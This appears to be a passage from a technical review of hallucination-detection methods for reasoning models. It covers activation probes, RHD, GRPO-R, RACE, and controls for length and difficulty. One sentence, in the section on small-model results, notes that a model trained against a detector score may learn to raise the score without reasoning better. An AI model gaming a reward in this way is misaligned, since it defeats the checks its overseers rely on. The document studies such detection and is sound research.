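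Standardising the rewards causes a separate problem. GRPO-R subtracts the mean $\mu$ of all the shaped step rewards in the group from each one and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and only then adds them up. The tokens in step $k$ of a $K$-step trace therefore receive

$$A_k = \frac{r_K + b_k - (K-k+1)\,\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The new term subtracts $\mu$ once for every step from the current one to the end. The mean $\mu$ can't be negative, because each trace's rewards add up to its final reward plus its first bonus. The term therefore penalizes every remaining step, so longer traces receive a larger total penalty.

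Suppose that the traces in a group average 10 steps, half of the traces are correct, and the first step's bonus is always 0.2. Then $\mu$ is (0.5 + 0.2)/10 = 0.07. The numerator for the first step is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 in a correct 20-step trace and 0.2 − 0.14 = 0.06 in a wrong two-step trace. Training would therefore make the first step of the correct trace less likely and that of the wrong trace more likely. Dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't help, since $\sigma$ is the same for the whole group.

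This per-step penalty would remain even if the score had zero weight. GRPO normally standardises one reward per attempt, with no per-step penalty. If Sun and colleagues' plain GRPO did the same, GRPO-R differed from it both by rewarding depth and by favouring traces with fewer steps. They tried weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the score, and accuracy was highest at 0.1 and fell at higher weights. A run with a weight of zero and the same standardisation as GRPO-R would have shown how much the score itself contributed.

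### A bound that holds for any reward

Sun and colleagues also present a theorem about how well the results of training carry over to new questions. For $n$ independent training traces, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_{\text{test}} - J_{\text{train}} \le 2\,\bar R_{\max}\,\mathcal{R}_n(\Pi) + \bar R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $J$ is the average total reward, $\bar R_{\max}$ is the largest possible total, and $\mathcal{R}_n(\Pi)$ is the Rademacher complexity. This complexity measures how flexible a class of policies is by how well their rewards can match a random pattern of pluses and minuses.

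The proof uses only the fact that the rewards are bounded, so it would work just as well with any other bounded bonus, even one unrelated to reasoning. In their summary of the ICLR paper, Sun and colleagues claim that the analysis establishes "stronger generalization guarantees". That would follow if the Reasoning Score reduced the complexity, which they assert but don't prove.

The bonus loosens the part of the bound that one can calculate. With a weight of 0.1 and a threshold of 4, it raises the largest total reward from 1.2 to 1.6. For 2,000 traces and 95% confidence, the last term rises from 0.033 to 0.044. The theorem also concerns the total reward including the bonus, so even a tighter bound wouldn't directly apply to the correctness of answers.

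### Results on two small models

Sun and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 maths problems, sampling 16 attempts at each. One was a DeepSeek distillation and the other was an ordinary Qwen model. They report these accuracies:

| Test | DeepSeek, untrained | DeepSeek, GRPO | DeepSeek, GRPO-R | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, GRPO | Qwen, GRPO-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
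| MATH500 | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.788 | 0.466 | 0.480 | 0.490 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.133 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.354 | 0.359 | 0.414 | 0.202 | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| GPQA, main set | 0.333 | 0.335 | 0.371 | 0.197 | 0.214 | 0.243 |
| GPQA, extended set | 0.339 | 0.359 | 0.357 | 0.211 | 0.266 | 0.275 |

GRPO-R matched or beat GRPO in nine of the ten comparisons, but the individual gains are small. On MATH500, the DeepSeek model solved nine more problems out of 500 with GRPO-R than with GRPO, which is less than the standard error of the difference if the two runs are treated as independent. On AIME, it solved one more problem out of 30, a gain of 0.033. Sun and colleagues say they averaged four sampled answers per question. But every AIME score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which such averages would rarely produce, so the results may rest on one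 answer per question.

The gain on GPQA-Diamond looks larger, at 11 questions out of 198. But the extended GPQA set of 546 questions contains the main set of 448, which contains Diamond. GRPO-R got about 16 more questions right than GRPO on the main set and one fewer on the extended set. If both results came from the same answers, GRPO-R must have got about 17 fewer right than GRPO on the 98 questions outside the main set. It seems more likely that the researchers sampled new answers for each set, and that chance variation between samples is about as large as the gains.

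The Qwen model's GPQA results are even less informative. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 0.25, and all nine of its scores are near or below that. A model can score below chance by failing to give its answer in the expected format, so training may have improved the model's formatting more than its ability to answer science questions.

These tests also measure only accuracy. Reducing hallucinated reasoning would mean fewer persuasive wrong traces, but a model could become more accurate while its remaining errors stayed as persuasive or became more so. A score used as a reward may also stop being a reliable detector, because training can teach a model to raise the score without reasoning better.

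### Choosing training data with RHD

Sun and colleagues also used RHD to choose examples for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's traces. They took traces in which the 14B DeepSeek distillation reached the right answer, ranked them by RHD, and trained a small model on the top 20% or 50%. For comparison, they trained it on random selections of the same size and on all the traces. The small model is listed as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in the results table but described as the 1.5B DeepSeek distillation in the text.

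| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA, main | GPQA, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.466 | 0.100 | 0.202 | 0.197 | 0.211 |
| Random 20% | 0.504 | 0.100 | 0.247 | 0.230 | 0.242 |
| RHD 20% | 0.520 | 0.100 | 0.263 | 0.210 | 0.249 |
| Random 50% | 0.488 | 0.033 | 0.187 | 0.248 | 0.266 |
| RHD 50% | 0.516 | 0.200 | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.242 |
| All | 0.488 | 0.100 | 0.217 | 0.210 | 0.214 |

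RHD's selection did better than a random one in seven of ten comparisons, tied in one and did worse in two. The GPQA scores are again close to guessing, so the most useful test is MATH500, where the gains were 8 problems with 20% of the data and 14 with 50%. There was only one random sample per size, and repeating the random selection several times would show how much the score varies with the choice of traces.

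It is also unclear which traces Sun and colleagues selected with RHD. A high RHD score means that a trace is suspect, but they write that they sorted the traces in descending order and kept the top. If they did exactly that, they trained the small model on the most suspect traces, and the gains would be evidence against RHD. They probably reversed the sign, since they say they aimed to keep the more truthful traces. Also training a model on the bottom 20% would settle the question, because if RHD is useful, that model should do worse than one trained on a random selection.

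## Controls against length, text and output confidence

Reading activations is worthwhile only if it provides information that simpler signals do not. It requires a model's weights and extra computation, while counting the tokens in a trace or searching it for words such as "wait" requires only the text. The probabilities of the tokens a model writes are also easier to get than its hidden states.

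A probe's AUROC doesn't show whether the probe adds information that a text classifier lacks. Suppose both have an AUROC of 0.80. If they rank the traces in the same order, combining them still gives 0.80. If their scores are normally distributed and their errors are independent, adding the scores gives 0.88.

Hidden states probably share some information with the text, because the model computes them from it. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe can estimate from hidden states how far a model has got through its trace, though less well on traces longer than 16,000 tokens. A correctness probe could therefore pick up trace length from this progress information.

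### Three kinds of failure

Subhnil and colleagues compared probes with the best rivals they could build without hidden states. They sampled 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 35,854 hard maths problems. About 20% of the smaller model's traces and 17% of the larger model's were wrong. Rollouts sorted the wrong traces into these groups:

- In a capability gap, rollouts almost never succeed, even from the bare problem, so the problem seems to be beyond the model.
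- In a near miss, the right answer stays within reach at every point tested, so another attempt may fix the failure.
- In the remaining traces, the right answer is within reach at first and then lost at one step, the unrecoverable step.

Subhnil and colleagues find that step from the best success rate at the current step or any later one,

$$V^*_t = \max_{t'\ge t}\hat p_{t'},$$

and the unrecoverable step is the first at which $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less. These are invented success rates for one trace of each kind:

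| Kind of failure | Bare problem | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost at one step | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Near miss | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, every rollout fails after step 2, but half succeed after step 3. The unrecoverable step is therefore step 4.

The label "beyond the model" describes a capability gap only loosely. The original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each rollout stopped at 4,096, so some of these problems may just need a longer attempt. Subhnil and colleagues say the label means only that the continuations they sampled failed.

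### What eleven text features can do

The main rival to the probe was a classifier made of decision trees, which predicted from eleven features of the text whether the final answer was right. The features include how often sentences check or backtrack (judged by lists of cue words), where the final answer appears, and how many sentences there are. These are the AUROCs on problems that neither method had seen in training:

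| Detector | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Text features, decision trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |

Before evaluating the probes, Subhnil and colleagues decided that a probe must beat the best baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states. This probe led by about 0.035, so it failed. If they had tried no baseline stronger than logistic regression, it would have passed on both models, with leads of 0.059 and 0.071. A detector can therefore pass this kind of test because the baselines are weak.

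Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC to about 0.815 on the smaller model and 0.813 on the larger one. The probe alone did almost as well. Its score seems to contain most of the information in the eleven features, plus a little more, so the text features add little when the hidden states are already available. Someone with only the text can still achieve most of the same detection performance.

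Length and difficulty account for part of the probe's success. When the researchers controlled for trace length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number, the AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72. The probe lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

Allowing attempts at the same problem to appear in both the training and test sets raised the AUROC by less than 0.01, to 0.817 on both models. Memorizing particular problems therefore made little difference here, though it could still matter with fewer problems and more attempts at each.

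Yuan and colleagues report a much larger advantage over text. They trained a probe on the hidden state of a trace's first step, and its AUROC was 0.197 higher than that of a classifier that weighted the words in that step by how distinctive they were. They conclude that the hidden states contain information absent from the text. They also found no significant difference in length between the first steps of right and wrong traces.

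This comparison is less demanding, though. If the word classifier had only about 100 problems to learn from, as the probes in the main experiment did, it could not learn much about thousands of possible words. It also received only the first step, while the hidden state can contain information about the question. The probe could therefore do better by picking up on the question's difficulty, without detecting anything about how the reasoning is going. The test would be fairer if the text classifier also received the question.

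### Which failures the probe misses

On both models, the probe catches near misses more often than other failures (at the same cutoff of 0.5 as before):

| Kind of failure | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Miss rate, 4B | Miss rate, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Lost at one step | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

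The probe does best on the rarest kind of failure, but much of the gap in miss rates between the lost traces and the near misses comes from simpler variables. Without controls, the gap is 22 percentage points on the smaller model and 35 on the larger. Controlling for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success reduces it to 3.7 and 12.5 points. Only the larger model's gap then exceeds 8 points, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth counting. Comparing traces with similar initial chances of success barely narrows the gap, so the other variables must account for most of the reduction.

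The text classifier may have the same weakness. A trace whose reasoning has gone wrong could still look finished, with a firm answer and little backtracking, and any detector that associates those features with success could miss it. Subhnil and colleagues did not break down the text classifier's misses by type of failure, so it's unclear whether the pattern is specific to hidden states.

It isn't fixed by the hidden states, at any rate, because the probe trained on rollout success rates reversed the order on the smaller model as well as the larger one. The table shows how often each probe gave a lost trace a better score than a near miss:

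| Probe | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers | 67% | 76% |
| Trained on rollout rates for wrong traces | 36% | 40% |

By definition, a near miss still has a success rate above 0.1 at the last point tested, and a lost trace doesn't. A probe trained directly on those rates therefore learns to score near misses higher than lost traces. Subhnil and colleagues think this explains the reversal, although the probes differed in more than their labels. The second probe was slightly worse at predicting final answers, by about 0.025.

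### Finding the fatal step by counting

Knowing that a trace is wrong is less useful than knowing where it went wrong. For a trace with $L$ steps, the length rule predicts that the unrecoverable step is

$$\hat t = \text{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big),$$

where $f$ is a single number fitted on other problems. If $f$ is 0.75 and a trace has 21 steps, the rule always picks step 15. It ignores what the steps contain.

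A predicted step counts as a hit if it lies within two steps of the labelled one. The pointer probe reads a complete trace and learns directly from labelled unrecoverable steps. The value probe learns to predict rollout success rates.

| Test | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, pointer probe, 2,289 traces | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4B, pointer probe, 818 traces from a separate set of rollouts | 42.9% | 44.6% |
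| 8B, value probe | 42.9% | 50.3% |

In ten training runs for the larger of the two 4B tests, the pointer probe never beat the rule. The rule works because traces typically go wrong about three-quarters of the way through. The value probe's estimates were, on average, further from the true rollout rates than a constant guess of zero would have been.

Some evidence suggests that the pointer probe learned more than length. An average of five versions of the probe beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training scheme, though the gain under another could have been chance. Exactly one of the two methods was right on about a third of the traces, and at least one was right on roughly 62% to 65%. Allowing two guesses raises coverage by itself, but a detector that combines the probe and the rule might still do better than either.

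Position also explains most of an apparent signal in the probe trained on final answers. On the larger model, the probe's estimate was 3.5 percentage points lower at the unrecoverable step than at other steps, but only half a point lower than at steps in a similar position in the trace. On the smaller model, the researchers detected no difference after matching positions.

A geometric measure, the distance between a step's hidden state and those of correct traces for the same problem, also did worse than position. Its AUROC for the unrecoverable step was 0.55 or 0.56, while position alone scored between 0.63 and 0.74. This shows how much any method for locating errors could gain from position, but it doesn't refute Alvarez and Baheri's GeoReason, which uses a more elaborate measure to look for invalid steps.

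### Noisy labels and misplaced tokens

Detection is hard partly because the label, by definition, depends on how the rest of the particular trace turns out. Subhnil and colleagues prove that a probe reading only the text so far cannot exactly recover the best reachable success rate if different continuations lead to different values. But the pointer probe reads the finished trace, so this limit cannot explain its failure.

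The researchers suspect that the labels are unreliable. If a continuation succeeds 20% of the time, eight independent rollouts will all fail about 17% of the time, so the step may look hopeless when it isn't. Labels based on 16 rollouts agreed with a more thorough reference in 75% of cases, and labels based on eight agreed in 64%. The researchers also relabelled 815 of the smaller model's lost traces with more rollouts, and 84 moved to another category, mostly to capability gaps. The highest score a perfect detector could reach against such labels is unknown.

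The token-position error adds to the uncertainty. The software processed traces in batches and padded the shorter ones with blank tokens, but did not shift the recorded positions to match. The probes therefore read hidden states up to 512 tokens too early. Subhnil and colleagues did not rerun the experiments with corrected positions, so a probe that reads the hidden states at the right positions could still detect the fatal step.

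Their best result for activations concerns a different question, whether a problem is beyond the model or merely one on which it went wrong partway. For each problem, they took one finished wrong trace and gave a classifier the features that transcoders found in it. These are the AUROCs:

| Input | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| Best rival without activations | 0.618 | 0.666 |
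| Hidden states from the same layers | 0.580 | 0.646 |

The best rival had access to information such as the question, trace lengths and token probabilities. The classifier beats it by 0.055 on the larger model, passing the 0.05 test, and by 0.049 on the smaller one, just failing it. The same kind of classifier on plain hidden states does worse than the rival.

The transcoder input is 40 to 64 times wider than the hidden states, so some of its advantage may come from width alone. A random expansion of the hidden states to the same size would have tested this. Removing problems with doubtful labels increased the gains to 0.065 and 0.083, but only because the baseline lost more accuracy than the transcoder classifier did. On the smaller model, the labels for 971 of the 1,722 problems came from a different trace than the classifier's input.

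### Adding hidden states to everything else

Li and colleagues measured the added value directly. They trained one detector on everything they could get without activations, then added a hidden-state probe and recorded the gain,

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^*+H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*),$$

where $S^*$ is the detector without activations and $H$ is the probe's score. $S^*$ combined the question, the text of the answer, its format, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers.

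The questions were about computer security, and the model answered them in two tasks, one multiple choice and one open-ended. In the open-ended task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue code. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that doesn't exist.

| Task and model | Without activations | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
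|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open-ended, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The hidden states alone performed best on the open-ended task, where a probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, but they added almost nothing to a prediction from the code itself. On Qwen, the code alone reached 0.98, and adding the hidden states gained only 0.004, even with a better method of reading them.

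The AUROC gains differ between the tasks partly because there were different amounts of error left to remove. One minus the AUROC is the share of right–wrong pairs that a detector puts in the wrong order. Adding hidden states reduced the number of misordered pairs by about 14% on the open-ended task and 16% to 17% on multiple choice. Adding Subhnil and colleagues' probe to their text features reduced it by 17% to 18%. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it makes the results look less contradictory than the raw gains do.

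Comparing against a weaker baseline can make hidden states look far more valuable. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and repeated answers from the inputs, the score of the detector without activations fell to 0.568 on Qwen's multiple-choice questions. Adding hidden states then raised the score by 0.257, compared with 0.029 when those inputs were included, but the final detector scored lower, at 0.825 instead of 0.849.

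Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are not reasoning models, and Qwen usually answered the multiple-choice questions with a single letter. A long reasoning trace gives a rival detector more text to use, but it also involves more computation that the text may not reveal. The experiment can't show which of these matters more.

### RACE and the text-only alternative

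A detector that doesn't use activations can still use more than word count. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes RACE, a method that compares the reasoning as well as the answers across several attempts at a question. In one example, a model had to name the city where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four attempts answered New York, so a check of the answers alone would have found fairly good agreement, but those three attempts reached the answer through different companies.

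RACE takes one main response and five further samples. A small model, trained for this purpose, first reduces each trace to the steps that lead to its answer. The method then adds up four scores, all of which are higher for more suspect responses:

- how far the steps of the main summary contradict the other summaries, with more weight on steps that matter to the answer
- how much the sampled answers differ in meaning
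- how poorly the main summary predicts the sampled answers
- what share of the names in the main trace are missing from its summary

If a trace mentions ten people and places and the summary keeps four of them, the last score is 0.6. The idea is that discarded names come from speculation.

RACE needs only text from the model it checks, so Wang and colleagues could use it on DeepSeek-R1 through a commercial interface. (It does use attention and token probabilities, but those of the small summarising model.) They tested seven reasoning models on four sets of factual questions. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the seven:

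| Questions | Answers only (SINdex) | Full traces only | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.756 | 0.605 | 0.786 |
| TriviaQA | 0.824 | 0.615 | 0.855 |
| Natural Questions | 0.703 | 0.603 | 0.756 |
| SQuAD | 0.769 | 0.554 | 0.796 |

RACE beat every rival method in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, all except QwQ-32B on SQuAD. Its average lead over SINdex, the method it uses for its answer score, was 0.03 to 0.05. The most useful of RACE's four scores compares the summarised reasoning. On HotpotQA, that score alone averaged 0.773 across five of the models, compared with 0.756 for the answer score alone and 0.790 for all four together. Comparing the full traces instead worked badly, presumably because two sound attempts can explore different ideas before they agree. The score based on missing names contributed little and reached only 0.51 to 0.57 by itself on HotpotQA.

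The method is fairly fast if generating several responses is practical. With a model distilled from DeepSeek, generating and comparing the answers took 41% more time than generating one response, and RACE took 49% more.

Wang and colleagues didn't compare RACE with any method that reads hidden states, so it's unknown whether activations would improve on it. They also limited responses to 2,048 tokens and dropped those in which the model hadn't finished reasoning, which excludes the long traces where errors are hardest to find. Like semantic entropy, RACE relies largely on disagreement between attempts, so it's probably poor at detecting errors that a model repeats in every attempt.

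### Controls a detector should pass

These results suggest some tests for any detector based on activations:

- Length: it should beat a score based on the number of tokens, and still work among traces of similar length. A detector that locates errors should also beat the length rule.
- Text and output confidence: it should improve a strong detector that already uses the text and the token probabilities.
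- Difficulty: it should separate right and wrong attempts at the same question.
- Unseen questions: no question should appear in both the training data and the test data.
- Unseen domains: it should work on a new subject without new labels or new settings.

Passing one of these doesn't guarantee passing another. Comparing attempts at the same question, for example, removes difficulty but not length.

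The table compares three detectors: Sun and colleagues' RHD, Chen and colleagues' deep-thinking ratio, and the streaming detector that Lu and colleagues trained to follow the state of a trace sentence by sentence. A detector marked "Not established" might still pass the test.

| Control | RHD | Deep-thinking ratio | Streaming detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Compared with length | Compared with length | Separate results for early and late errors |
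| Text | Compared with models that read the trace | Not in the main comparison | Not established |
| Output confidence | Compared with perplexity | Compared with four confidence measures | Not established |
| Difficulty | Right and wrong traces of the same question | Only when choosing among sampled answers | Not established |
| Unseen questions | Two-fold validation, with details unclear | Nothing to train | Not established |
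| Unseen domains | Separate weights for each subject | Same thresholds for maths and science | Not established |

RHD has the best control for difficulty, and the deep-thinking ratio has the strongest case for working across subjects without adjustment. But comparing two signals shows only which is better. Li and colleagues ran a stronger test, which shows whether using both signals is better than using one.

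The deep-thinking ratio also has a modest lead over self-certainty, a measure of output confidence. It correlated more strongly with accuracy in 20 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and less strongly in the other 12.

Chen and colleagues also compare the ratio with log-probability and negative perplexity. For the smaller GPT-OSS model at its high setting on AIME 2025, they report correlations with accuracy of 0.455 for log-probability and −0.795 for negative perplexity. Perplexity is a fixed function of the tokens' average log-probability, so sorting responses by either measure should produce the same five bins, and only the spacing between bins could change the correlation. Spacing alone is unlikely to cause such a large reversal. Either the two calculations differed in some other way, or correlations over five bins are too unreliable to rank the ratio against measures of confidence.
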